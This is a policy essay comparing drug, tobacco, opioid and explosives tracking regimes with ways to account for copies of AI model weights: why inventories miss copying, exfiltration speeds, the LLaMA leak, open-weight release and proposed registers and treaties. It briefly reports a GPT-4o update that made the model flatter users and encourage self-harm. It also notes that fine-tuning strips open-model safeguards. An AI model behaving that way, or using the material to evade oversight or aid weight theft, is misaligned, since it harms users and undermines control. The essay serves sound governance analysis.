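The American Drug Supply Chain Security Act does more to record each pack's route. *A Refill on Relief*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says that manufacturers, repackagers, wholesalers and dispensers must exchange data electronically under requirements that took effect in November 2023. Freyr's *DSCSA Final Compliance Deadline for Small Dispensers* adds that the data must cover individual packages and that the codes hold much the same four items as in Europe. Investigators can reconstruct a pack's path by asking each owner in turn. However, the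 act doesn't require pharmacies to cancel a code when they sell the pack, so a copied code can pass at several counters until someone compares the records. There are also gaps at the end of the chain, because a notice from the FDA, the US drug regulator, exempts small pharmacies from certain requirements until 27 November 2027 (*Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*).

### Cigarettes and the question of who keeps the codes

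Medicine makers are mostly victims of the crime, but much cigarette smuggling has involved genuine cigarettes that left the factory legally and then disappeared on the way to a market with lower taxes. The World Health Organization's Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, in force since 2018, therefore requires its members to set up tracking systems with a unique, non-removable marking on each cigarette packet, and forbids them to delegate this duty to the tobacco industry.

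The EU's Tobacco Products Directive of 2014 created a similar system. Since May 2019, cigarette packets have had to carry a code supplied by an issuer independent of the tobacco industry. Officials can use the code to find out where and when a factory made the packet, and its intended market and route. Everyone who handles the packet on its way to the shop has to record its arrival and departure, although they can scan a sealed carton or pallet instead of each packet inside. If customs officers find a load of cigarettes in the wrong country, they can look up the last company that recorded having it.

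The records end with delivery to the shop, and nobody scans packets at the till, so a copied code on a packet sold illegally will be found only if an inspector buys or seizes the packet. KPMG's yearly estimates for Philip Morris put the illicit trade at roughly 8% of EU cigarette consumption in both 2019 and 2022, with no obvious drop. These estimates need some caution because a cigarette company paid for them, and smuggling might have grown without the codes.

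The medicine databases, by contrast, belong to non-profit bodies that the manufacturers set up and pay for. This is reasonable when manufacturers want to find fakes. The tobacco rules are the better model when the manufacturer might be the one diverting the product.

### Seventy-six billion pills on record

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has traced opioid painkillers through shipping reports since the late 1970s. Manufacturers and distributors must report their stocks, purchases and sales to a database called ARCOS. Only registered companies, pharmacies and doctors may handle the drugs, and the DEA limits how much of each drug manufacturers may make in total each year and divides that quota among them. The tablets have no serial numbers, so an officer who finds one on the street can't look up where it came from.

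The detailed records became public in July 2019, after The Washington Post and HD Media, a West Virginia newspaper publisher, had fought for a year to get them, according to CNN (2019). The drug companies and the government had both opposed the release. The records showed that companies had distributed 76 billion pills between 2006 and 2012, which WUSF's *Opioid Epidemic 'Road Map' Shows 76 Billion Pills Distributed* (2019) converts to 36 pills per person per year in the United States. For this total, The Washington Post (2019) counted only oxycodone and hydrocodone, which make up three-quarters of opioid pill shipments to pharmacies, and left out about ten other opioids in the database.

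Some small towns received far more pills than the averages suggest. PBS's *Drug distributors missed suspicious opioid sales to West Virginia, lawmakers say* reports that 20.8 million pills went to Williamson, a town of 2,900 people, between 2006 and 2016. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018) examined such shipments. VOA cites one of its examples, in which the wholesaler McKesson sent an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day in 2007 to a single pharmacy in Kermit, a town of about 400 people. That is about 24 pills a day per resident. The pharmacy could have served people from other towns, but hardly enough of them to explain this volume.

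Comparing shipments against receipts would have shown very few of these pills missing, because registered distributors shipped them to registered pharmacies, which usually dispensed them on prescription. The DEA told its auditors that OxyContin, a strong oxycodone tablet, reached abusers through fraudulent prescriptions, over-prescribing, theft, illegal sales and patients who went from doctor to doctor. The sign of diversion was the size of the orders, and someone had to judge that they were too large to make medical sense.

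The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) explains why this happened too rarely. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so the DEA often had to wait a year for complete data. Its analysts could only compile their leads for 2017 during 2018, and a problem that began in 2018 would not show up until 2019. *Drug Control* (2020), from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, likewise found that the DEA's systems provided no real-time analysis. It suggested using algorithms to spot unusual patterns, though dividing the number of pills by the population would have been enough to spot the one in Kermit.

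The DEA's second source of warnings was the reports that companies must file on suspicious orders. It built a database for these reports in 2008, but the database contained reports from only eight of the about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors required to file them. Those eight had special agreements with headquarters. The others sent their reports to regional offices, which never entered them in the database. When the inspector general asked to see those reports, the DEA couldn't find them.

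Meanwhile, the DEA raised the production quota for oxycodone from 34,482 kg in 2002 to 153,750 kg in 2013, an increase of 346%. It made its first large cut, of about a quarter, in 2017. A quota is supposed to match medical and other legitimate needs, but the DEA also considered manufacturers' sales in previous years when setting it. Pills that went to addicts could therefore help to justify a higher quota for the next year, a danger that limits based on past use generally share.

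Better data wouldn't have solved everything, because a large shipment is grounds for suspicion but not enough evidence for the DEA to close a business. ARCOS tracks drugs only as far as the pharmacy. State databases hold the prescriptions, and some states limit or prohibit federal access. KFF Health News' *America Was Saturated With 76 Billion Pain Pills For Half A Decade* notes that the companies say they were supplying patients who had legitimate prescriptions. In a 2015 California case, the DEA's lawyers refused to suspend a doctor immediately because the file didn't include any of the prescriptions in question. A federal judge had also criticised the agency for presenting too little evidence in its cases.

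The DEA could act quickly when it chose to. In 2011 and 2012, two operations against Florida pain clinics that sold prescriptions led to 118 arrests, the closure of at least 40 clinics and the immediate suspension of 63 registrations. But in the following five years the agency issued only one immediate suspension in Florida. It more often began an ordinary revocation, which let the doctor or company keep operating until the case was decided. From 2010 to 2017, the head of the agency took an average of 302 days to make a final decision after a judge had recommended one, though the delay was much shorter by the end of that period.

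The DEA had a closed system of registered holders, a legal ceiling on production and decades of shipping records, yet diversion continued for years. The records were most useful afterwards, to journalists and to the plaintiffs in thousands of lawsuits. A regulator that wants to act on such records in time has to decide beforehand which figures will trigger an inspection, who will carry it out and how soon, and what the inspector may stop on the spot.

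### Markers that have to survive a bomb

Barcodes and delivery notes are little help once an explosive has detonated. Governments have tried putting markers into explosives for two purposes, to find a bomb before it goes off and to identify the explosive afterwards.

In December 1988 a plastic explosive bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Plastic explosives give off very little vapour, so dogs and detectors have trouble finding them. The Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection, signed in Montreal in 1991, requires manufacturers to add a chemical that evaporates more easily. The original annex listed four chemicals, with minimum concentrations between 0.1% and 0.5% by weight. Member states must ban the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives. They must also control or use up their old stocks, within three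 years for most holders and fifteen for the military and police.

All manufacturers can use the same chemical marker, so an airport officer who detects it learns that the bag probably contains an explosive, but not who made it. The marker works only where there is a dog or a detector. Its effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the bombers who gave up or chose another explosive.

Switzerland has gone further since 1980 by requiring explosives to contain particles that identify the manufacturer and the period of production. A common type is a plastic grain smaller than a pinhead, with coloured layers whose order works as a code. After an explosion, investigators search the debris for surviving grains and read the layers under a microscope. They then need sales records to turn the factory and production period into a list of buyers.

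The United States tested such particles in the late 1970s. In May 1979 a bomb in a pickup truck killed a man in Maryland, and investigators found coded grains in the wreckage. The code led them to a dealer's records and helped convict James McFillin, a relative of the victim by marriage. Two months later, an explosion hit an Arkansas plant that was working with tagged explosives, and the manufacturers and the makers of the particles disagreed about the cause. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in *Taggants in Explosives* (1980) that the particles had reacted in tests with one type of smokeless powder and one booster explosive. It considered this a question to resolve before any general tagging requirement, which Congress never imposed.

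The dispute returned after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, when Congress ordered a new study of tagging but left out black and smokeless powder, which gun owners use and which are common in American pipe bombs. In *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998), the National Research Council advised against requiring identification particles at the time, because of unresolved doubts about their cost, safety and usefulness. Swiss experience with tagging was encouraging but came from a small country with few bombings. American mines and quarries used over two million tonnes of explosives a year. If tagged, these explosives would leave particles in crushed stone, and then in roads and concrete, so an investigator might find old particles from a quarry among the new ones from a bomb.

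The Maryland case shows that the method can work. The objection is that the whole industry would pay to tag every tonne of explosives, while the police would read the tags in only a handful of cases, and in even fewer if many bombers used untagged materials.

### Goods that never had a tag

The Oklahoma City bombers made most of their bomb from ammonium nitrate fertiliser and racing fuel, and particles added at explosives factories would not have marked either ingredient. Opioid tracing has the same limitation. The inspector general notes that synthetic opioids such as fentanyl are made in factories abroad and smuggled into the United States. These drugs never appear in ARCOS, however promptly legal companies report. The Commission's review of medicines likewise found that most known fakes were in the illegal trade, often on unauthorised websites.

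A missing tag can suggest that goods are illegal, provided that all legal goods have one and somebody checks. A pharmacist can refuse a pack without a code, and a police officer who finds unmarked plastic explosive has good reason to ask where it came from. But a customer of an illegal website can't check the database and may not want to. Tags are useful where people scan them and have a reason to care about the result. To deal with goods made outside the system, the authorities have to look for the people making them or control the ingredients and equipment they need.

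## What changes when the goods can be copied

The IAEA's main method of detecting nuclear theft is to check whether any material is missing. That method would not detect the theft of an AI model by copying, because the owner still has the original.

### Why the books still balance

Suppose that a licensee starts the month with 40 registered checkpoints, saves 12 more, deletes 10 and counts 42 at the end. The IAEA's formula for material unaccounted for gives

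MUF = 40 + 12 − 10 − 42 = 0

Now an employee copies one checkpoint to a portable drive and takes it home. All 42 files are still there, so the count still matches the books. The employee has made one unrecorded addition, by creating the copy, and one unrecorded removal, by carrying it out, and the two cancel:

MUF = 40 + (12 + 1) − (10 + 1) − 42 = 0

A plutonium thief can manage only the removal.

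None of the IAEA's refinements help detect copying. A verifier can eliminate measurement error by counting the files exactly and checking each one against its hash, but the balance still won't reveal the theft. Closing the books every hour instead of every year doesn't help either. Nor does measuring more containers, because the sampling formula only works if the thief has to empty some of them, and copying empties none.

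A count of files can still reveal a lost drive or an undeclared model, but a count that matches the records is no evidence that the weights haven't leaked.

Spies have for years exploited the fact that copying a file leaves the original in place. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Nevo, who led a study at the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. One of his examples is the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and which experts attribute to Russian intelligence. The attackers hid a back door in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed, and used it to spy on more than 200 of them, including the Pentagon. They went undetected for about 14 months. The victims had no missing documents, and the attack was discovered only when a security firm saw suspicious activity on its clients' networks.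 Investigators know which networks the attackers entered, but not everything they copied.

### A terabyte in fourteen minutes

A frontier model is a large file, though not large enough to be hard to move. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the French company's newest model 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte each, that makes 1.05 terabytes. A line that carries 10 gigabits per second needs

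1.05 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 840 seconds

or 14 minutes. With the weights rounded to half a byte each, it needs 7 minutes. These are best cases, since they assume that the thief has the line to himself and that nobody limits outgoing traffic.

The speed matters because it removes a delay that nuclear inspectors rely on, the time a country needs to turn diverted material into bomb parts. A thief with the right chips and software can start using stolen weights as soon as the file has loaded. An alarm could stop the transfer while it is under way, but by the next morning it could only start an investigation.

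Bytes are also a poor measure of how much has gone missing. The 1.05-terabyte file and its half-size version have much the same abilities, so a verifier can't set a significant quantity in terabytes as the IAEA does in kilograms. A thief needs only one complete copy, apart from backups, and can fine-tune the model to change its hash. The file emits no neutrons for a detector to pick up, and if it is encrypted, a customs officer who inspects the drive sees what look like random numbers.

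Even if the verifier recovers an unaltered copy, it doesn't reveal which holder leaked it unless the developer marked each holder's copy differently. Nobody has to scan a copy before using it, and someone who runs stolen weights on private hardware has no reason to check a register.

Deletion may be the hardest thing to verify. An owner can prove that a drive was destroyed by shredding it in front of an inspector, but to prove that no copy of the model survives, the owner would have to show that nobody ever made another one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that once a model has spread, there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. This complicates any law that orders a dangerous model destroyed, as the Sanders and Casar bill would, because the department's confidence that no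 copy survived would depend on how well somebody had recorded the model's history from the first checkpoint onwards.

### What a verifier can still count

Model weights cost almost nothing to copy but are expensive to produce. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. They think countries could verify compliance because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them.

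A rough calculation supports this. Mistral Large 4 uses only 52 billion of its weights for each token. Suppose that Mistral trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb then gives

C ≈ 6 × (52 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A training run of about 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) takes 4.3 million chip-hours, or 2,000 chips running day and night for three months. This assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about what a common AI chip from 2022 achieves in training. A chip can't be in two buildings at once, and an hour spent on one run isn't available for another. A verifier can therefore draw up a balance of chip-hours that works much more like the balance for plutonium. The chip-hour balance becomes less useful as methods improve, though. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to become more capable over time, and they warn that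 advances in development methods could weaken their proposal.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the examples in that model's card all use eight. For the company's previous large model, with 675 billion parameters, vLLM's *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512* lists a setup with eight Nvidia H200 chips, or four of the newer B200s if the weights are compressed. Eight chips fit in a single server. Chip tracking would therefore be a serious obstacle for a thief who wanted to run thousands of copies, for instance to automate research or serve a whole country, but it would do little against a criminal group that wanted one copy to help it write malware.

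A data centre's operator can also count the bytes leaving the site, provided they leave over the network. The site has a known number of outgoing lines, each with a maximum speed, and the operator can measure and limit the traffic on them.

The operator can also count the people who are able to read the weights. Nevo doubts that any head of an AI company has 50 employees whom he or she trusts with at least 98% confidence not to steal weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But suppose there are 50, and that their decisions are independent. Then

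chance of no leak = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

To have a 90% chance of no leak, the company would have to limit access to five such people or be 99.8% sure of each of the 50. The 98% is only an illustration, but the formula explains why security experts care so much about the length of the access list. That list should include accounts and programs as well as people, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account can read whatever the employee can.

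### Secret papers, cryptographic keys and preview films

Governments tried to account for copyable things long before AI models existed. In the classic system for secret papers, each document has a number, somebody signs for it, and the office periodically checks its safes against the list. In 1990 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, inventoried all its secret documents. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (1991), 12,000 were missing, on a wide range of subjects.

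The laboratory later accounted for about 2,000 of them. In January 1991 it was still missing more than 10,000 out of roughly 600,000, including papers on the design of nuclear weapons and X-ray lasers. Officials told GAO that they blamed poor record-keeping, not theft. They may well have been right, since decades of careless filing could be expected to produce a gap of about that size, under 2%. But the laboratory hadn't assessed what the missing papers could reveal, so nobody could give assurance that the secrets were safe. A theft could have gone unnoticed among the clerical errors, much as one could within the measurement error at a reprocessing plant.

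GAO also examined the US arms control agency, which did worse. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Agency Criticized for Its Handling of Top-Secret Documents* reports that the agency's records were little help in finding scores of missing papers and safes. The agency's negotiating team had no log of top-secret documents.

Even perfect records wouldn't have stopped someone from photocopying the documents. In 1969 Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, took home volumes of a secret history of the Vietnam War, later known as the Pentagon Papers, copied them and returned them to his safe. Numbering does give each document a keeper who has to answer for it, and it makes the loss of an original visible, at least where somebody keeps the list up to date.

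Cryptographic keys are closer to weights. A key is a secret number used to encrypt and decrypt messages, and anyone who copies it can read them. The U.S. armed forces account for keys more strictly than for most documents. Each item has an accounting legend code, a number that indicates the minimum accounting controls for that item, according to the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems. The Navy manual *EKMS-1B* (2010) covers keys from issue to disposal and includes instructions for an inventory every six months. At a watch station, the incoming supervisor and a witness check the keys at every change of shift, and both sign the list. The U.S. Army's *Safeguarding and Controlling Communications Security Material* applies to both electronic and physical keys.

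These checks failed against John Walker, a Navy communications specialist who sold keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years. He and an accomplice photographed the key lists and put them back, so the inventories showed nothing missing. The FBI arrested him in 1985 after a tip from his former wife.

The military can change its keys, so a copied key is useless for messages sent after the next change, although it still opens old ones that somebody has recorded. AI developers lack this advantage because a stolen model goes on working indefinitely. But they could adopt another military practice, which is to send keys in encrypted form so that few people ever handle a readable version. If a developer stores its weights encrypted and lets only certain machines decrypt them, the verifier can count those machines, which is easier than counting copies of the file. This protection fails if anyone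 extracts the readable weights from one of the machines.

Film studios took another approach. They mark the preview copies they send to Oscar voters with a hidden code for each recipient. In 2004, the codes on leaked films led to Carmine Caridi, an actor who had given his copies to an acquaintance. The Academy expelled him, and a federal court ordered him to pay Warner Bros. $300,000. In 2015, however, the code on a leaked copy of *The Hateful Eight* led to an executive who said he had never seen the disc. The code identifies whose copy leaked, but not necessarily who leaked it, and the film stays on the internet either way. Marking is most useful when a leak could damage the recipient's reputation and career.

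### The LLaMA leak of 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta began accepting applications from researchers for LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the entire package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes the leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

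At two bytes per weight, the four models total about 236 gigabytes, which a household connection of 100 megabits per second can download in a little over five hours. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing method in which everyone who downloads a file can also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down.

Meta tried to limit the spread. On 20 March it sent a copyright complaint to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about material it believed was hosting the model or helping people download it. GitHub's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) records that GitHub applied the complaint to a network of 403 repositories, meaning one project and the copies other users had made of it. This can't have affected the BitTorrent copies much. In June, two US senators still described the model as available to anyone, anywhere in the world.

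In a letter published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023), Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also asked, as a regulator would, how many researchers Meta had approved, how it chose them, and what it had done to track the model's distribution and use. A list of recipients would have supplied some suspects, but it couldn't have identified which of them posted the link, because their copies were identical.

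Nevo doesn't regard LLaMA as a major security failure, because Meta gave the weights to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to open them up anyway. It released the next version, Llama 2, for public download that July. He is similarly relaxed about Miqu, a Mistral model that an employee of one of the company's customers posted anonymously in 2024. Mistral's chief executive jokingly suggested that the uploader credit the company. So neither case is good evidence of how well a determined company could protect its weights, but both are better evidence of what happens after a leak, since neither company got its model back.

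### Releasing the weights on purpose

Many developers publish their weights deliberately, which is called open-weight release. Mistral put the weights of Mistral Large 4 on Hugging Face on 29 October 2026. The licence lets people train the model further and use it commercially, but anyone offering it as a service needs a separate agreement. Mistral can enforce this requirement against a company that advertises such a service, but it can't know what everyone else does with the weights.

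Once a model's weights are openly released, custody ends, in the sense that no identifiable holder answers for each copy. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone. They contrast it with GPT-4o, which OpenAI kept on its own servers. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do that for copies of gpt-oss-120b on other people's computers. A register could still list an open model's hash and release date, which would help a verifier recognise it, but a list of holders would be out of date within minutes.

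Open release also removes the safeguards around the model. A user can switch off any filter that comes with it and fine-tune it until it stops refusing requests. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but that figure applies only to the model as Mistral published it, not to modified versions.

Defenders of openness have good arguments. Hawley and Blumenthal, though critical of Meta, acknowledged in their letter that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses when they have the full model, and that concentrating AI in a few companies threatens competition. Casper and colleagues see wider research and decentralised power as the main benefits of openness.

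The evidence since then is clearest for research. Casper and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model allowed independent safety research on a system close to the frontier. Nevo thinks even the LLaMA leak taught researchers that safeguards added by fine-tuning don't hold once people have the weights. On the decentralisation of power, Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Mistral's own model card ranks Chinese open models above Large 4, so American companies clearly face foreign competition. It is much harder to establish whether this has made AI safer or more competitive overall.

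There is also evidence of harm. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open language models to disable their safeguards. They add that researchers struggle to track how far open models spread and what people use them for. This difficulty is a direct result of giving up custody, and it makes the benefits as hard to measure as the harms.

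If nobody can control the copies, any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In some experiments, this greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons and related subjects, and one team's filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. But researchers who applied a version of it to gpt-oss found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make that process laborious.

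Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with access through their own servers, where they can watch how people use it and still withdraw it. Mistral previewed Large 4 this way on 6 October, about three weeks before it published the weights. But it had already promised to publish them by the end of the month, which left it little room to withhold them if the preview had gone badly.

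## Registers of models and their copies

Until a developer publishes a model's weights and so gives up custody of them, a register can in principle record where every copy is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. A register of models is correct if every listed copy is at its recorded location, and complete if no copies are missing from the list.

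Inspectors can check the register's correctness by computing the hash of each listed file on site. At two gigabytes per second, this takes about 17 minutes for a 2-terabyte model, so recounting a developer's whole stock would be quick. By contrast, the IAEA finds it "time consuming and costly" to re-establish a nuclear plant's inventory. Completeness is much harder to check, because making an unlisted copy removes nothing from the listed stock. How well inspectors can check it depends partly on what the developer had to declare.

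### What developers would declare

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, want national governments to keep a central database of frontier models. Each entry would give the model's size and architecture, the data and computing used to train it, the developer's hardware, the security around the model, its test results and whether its weights are open. Developers would register a model before releasing it, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. They wouldn't need a licence or have to meet any standard. A developer that failed to register would pay a percentage of its yearly turnover, but the main pressure to register would come from customers, because any company using a frontier model would have to check that it was registered. Like the codes on medicine packs, this check would work only with people who want to obey the law.

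An entry of this kind describes a model as a product rather than tracking its individual copies. The contents that McKernon and colleagues list in their summary don't include a hash, a location or the number of copies, and developers would never have to register a model they used only internally. To limit paperwork, developers could also group models into families and keep the information current only for the most capable member on each measure. This would make tracing harder, because the version that matters may be an otherwise mediocre one that somebody has fine-tuned for a forbidden purpose. McKernon and colleagues mainly want governments to know what frontier models can do and whom to hold responsible, and they didn't design the registry for tracing.

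The US government once asked AI developers who had their models' weights. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require developers of powerful models to report on their training, on who owned and possessed the weights and how the developers protected them, and on the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. The distinction between ownership and possession is useful because one company may own weights that are stored on another company's servers.

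The legal basis was a Korean War law, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Earlier administrations had mostly used that power for one-off surveys of defence industries, and the last survey of the AI sector dated from 1994. Opponents argued that a law about production couldn't support restrictions. The Institute for Law & AI considered that argument legally dubious, but it found a permanent peacetime reporting duty unusual and potentially troubling as an extension of presidential power.

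The Commerce Department announced on social media in January 2024 that it had begun requiring reports under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but it didn't publish what they had to contain. That September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any company ever reported who held its model weights, let alone which buildings they were kept in.

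Days before the revocation, the department had also issued an export control on weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and 18 allied countries. An export licence application names the recipient, the destination and the intended use, so the rule would have produced a record of authorised exports, but not a list of copies within the United States. It also excluded openly released weights, in keeping with American export law's general exemption for published software. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

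The closest thing to a list of copies is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security measures for unreleased weights include a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store them. Signatories also encrypt the stored weights and monitor access to those devices, with an alert if someone copies weights to a device that the company doesn't manage.

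This list is very nearly what a verifier would want, but the developer keeps it and doesn't have to send it to Brussels routinely. A signatory may use other measures that achieve the same security goals. The commitment ends once the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

### The rules in 2026

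The AI Act has something like early registration. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers plan such runs long in advance, so the notice can arrive before training has finished. The Commission then publishes a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk. The notice identifies the model and its provider, but not the model's checkpoints or their locations.

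California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer, issue a report when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including those never sold. New York registers developers but does not inventory their files.

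The June 2026 executive order relies on voluntary access, so nothing at the federal level has replaced the lapsed question about possession. China has required companies since 2023 to file the generative AI services they offer to the public, which amounts to a register of products. The duty to register exports of large models' weights, which took effect in October 2026, instead covers the movement of the files themselves. It resembles the abandoned American rule and would also miss a copy that stays in the country or is secretly carried abroad.

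All these duties depend on what a company chooses to disclose. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. To check a list of copies, a government would need inspectors with access to the machines. The most detailed plan for such inspectors comes from people who want to stop frontier training altogether.

### A draft treaty that follows the chips

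Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. The draft would require approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP, prohibit those above 10²⁴ FLOP, and limit further training of models that existed before the treaty to 10²³ FLOP.

Before a run that needs approval, the country concerned sends the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate, a report containing all the training code, all the training data and a FLOP estimate. Inspectorate staff can look at the data only under supervision, and the site logs their access. American and Chinese inspectors then have to be physically present and approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques from an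 approved list.

The inspectorate agrees in advance on a set of small changes that the developer may make during training, and the developer reports each one. The developer must also hand over checkpoints on request, including the final model, and the inspectorate can order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. Inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of the building.

Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report at all. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach that figure and two years to reach 10²⁴. They chose the limits partly so that hobbyists wouldn't break them by accident. But suppose that somebody takes an older model and trains it further in 12 runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each. The total is

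12 × (9 × 10²¹) = 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP

which is above the limit for further training, although no single run is large enough to report. Sixteen H100s could do it in under 12 weeks. The treaty's articles don't settle whether successive runs on one model add up. If they do, an inspector would need a record of which model each run started from in order to add them.

The draft's rules for chips are far more thorough. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each country must move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared buildings. It must also submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors may watch the move. When chips cross a border, both countries coordinate the route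 and receipt with the inspectorate. Broken chips count as working until the inspectorate certifies their destruction.

No article sets up such a chain of custody for weights. A developer has to supply checkpoints if the inspectorate asks for them, but it doesn't have to list the copies it keeps, announce that it is sending one to another site, or prove that it has deleted one. The later articles add little. Article XIII provides for tests of new models at the inspectorate's own facilities or at monitored data centres, and gives countries access to models they didn't train only if the owner agrees. Article XV requires a country that leaves the treaty to give up or disable its chip clusters and other assets that could help it build superintelligence, such as chip-making equipment. Those assets might include weights, but the article gives no method for counting them.

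MIRI's *Summary* explains that the treaty concentrates on hardware because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while AI chips pass through a few bottlenecks. This choice suits the treaty, which is meant to prevent the creation of more capable models and lets people keep using existing ones, dozens of which are larger than the new limit. For weights already released openly, Scher and colleagues aim only to prevent large modifications. The theft of a copy of a permitted model would hardly affect the treaty's purpose, but it would defeat the purpose of a licence that names who may hold the model.

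### Looking for copies nobody listed

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, also ends up focusing on hardware. She takes 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes and looks for an equivalent of each in model development and computing. She judges each tool by how complex it would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start.

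Her equivalent of the physical inventory listing, the itemised count of a nuclear plant's stock, is a confidential report on the equipment in a data centre, including chips, memory, storage units and cooling. She rates its feasibility as low because it needs a central authority with the power to demand it. The report would list the drives but not the files on them, much like a nuclear inventory that listed the drums but not the plutonium inside. A register of models would therefore have to link each file to the drives that hold it.

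For model development itself, Krawec sees more promise in voluntary reports and public information. Countries can send the IAEA more information than their agreements require, and send it more often. AI developers already do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe new models' abilities and risks. She suggests adding summaries of the computing used, known misuse and participation in outside audits. She considers this moderately feasible, since it depends on the companies' goodwill, though the threat of legislation might help. Companies are unlikely to report copies voluntarily if they would rather not discuss them.

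Krawec's favourite is the IAEA's database of open sources. Software collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the results. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission, using model announcements, patents and shipping records. It would help check whether the register is complete, because an analyst could notice a paper about a model that isn't on it. It would not reveal a copy on an employee's drive that nobody has mentioned publicly.

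The people most likely to know about such a copy work at the company. The United Nations brief lists whistleblower protection as one way to check developers' claims. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids retaliation against anyone who reports falsified declarations or other violations, makes confidentiality agreements unenforceable against such reports, and offers asylum to informants and their families.

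The draft also allows up to 20 short-notice inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country. These would be less useful for weights than for chips. The country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, but someone could send out a terabyte of data over a fast connection in 14 minutes. An inspection also needs the agreement of every member of the treaty's council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself.

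### One model's life in a register

A register entry meant for tracing would need seven fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identity | A permanent number, with every name the developer uses for the model |
| Parent | The entry that this model came from, the method, and the FLOP added |
| Hash | The hash of the weights in a standard format |
| Holder | The company or agency answerable for each copy |
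| Location | The site and the storage device |
| Copies | The number of complete stored copies, with a line for each |
| Status | In training, in internal use, on sale, shelved, openly released or retired |

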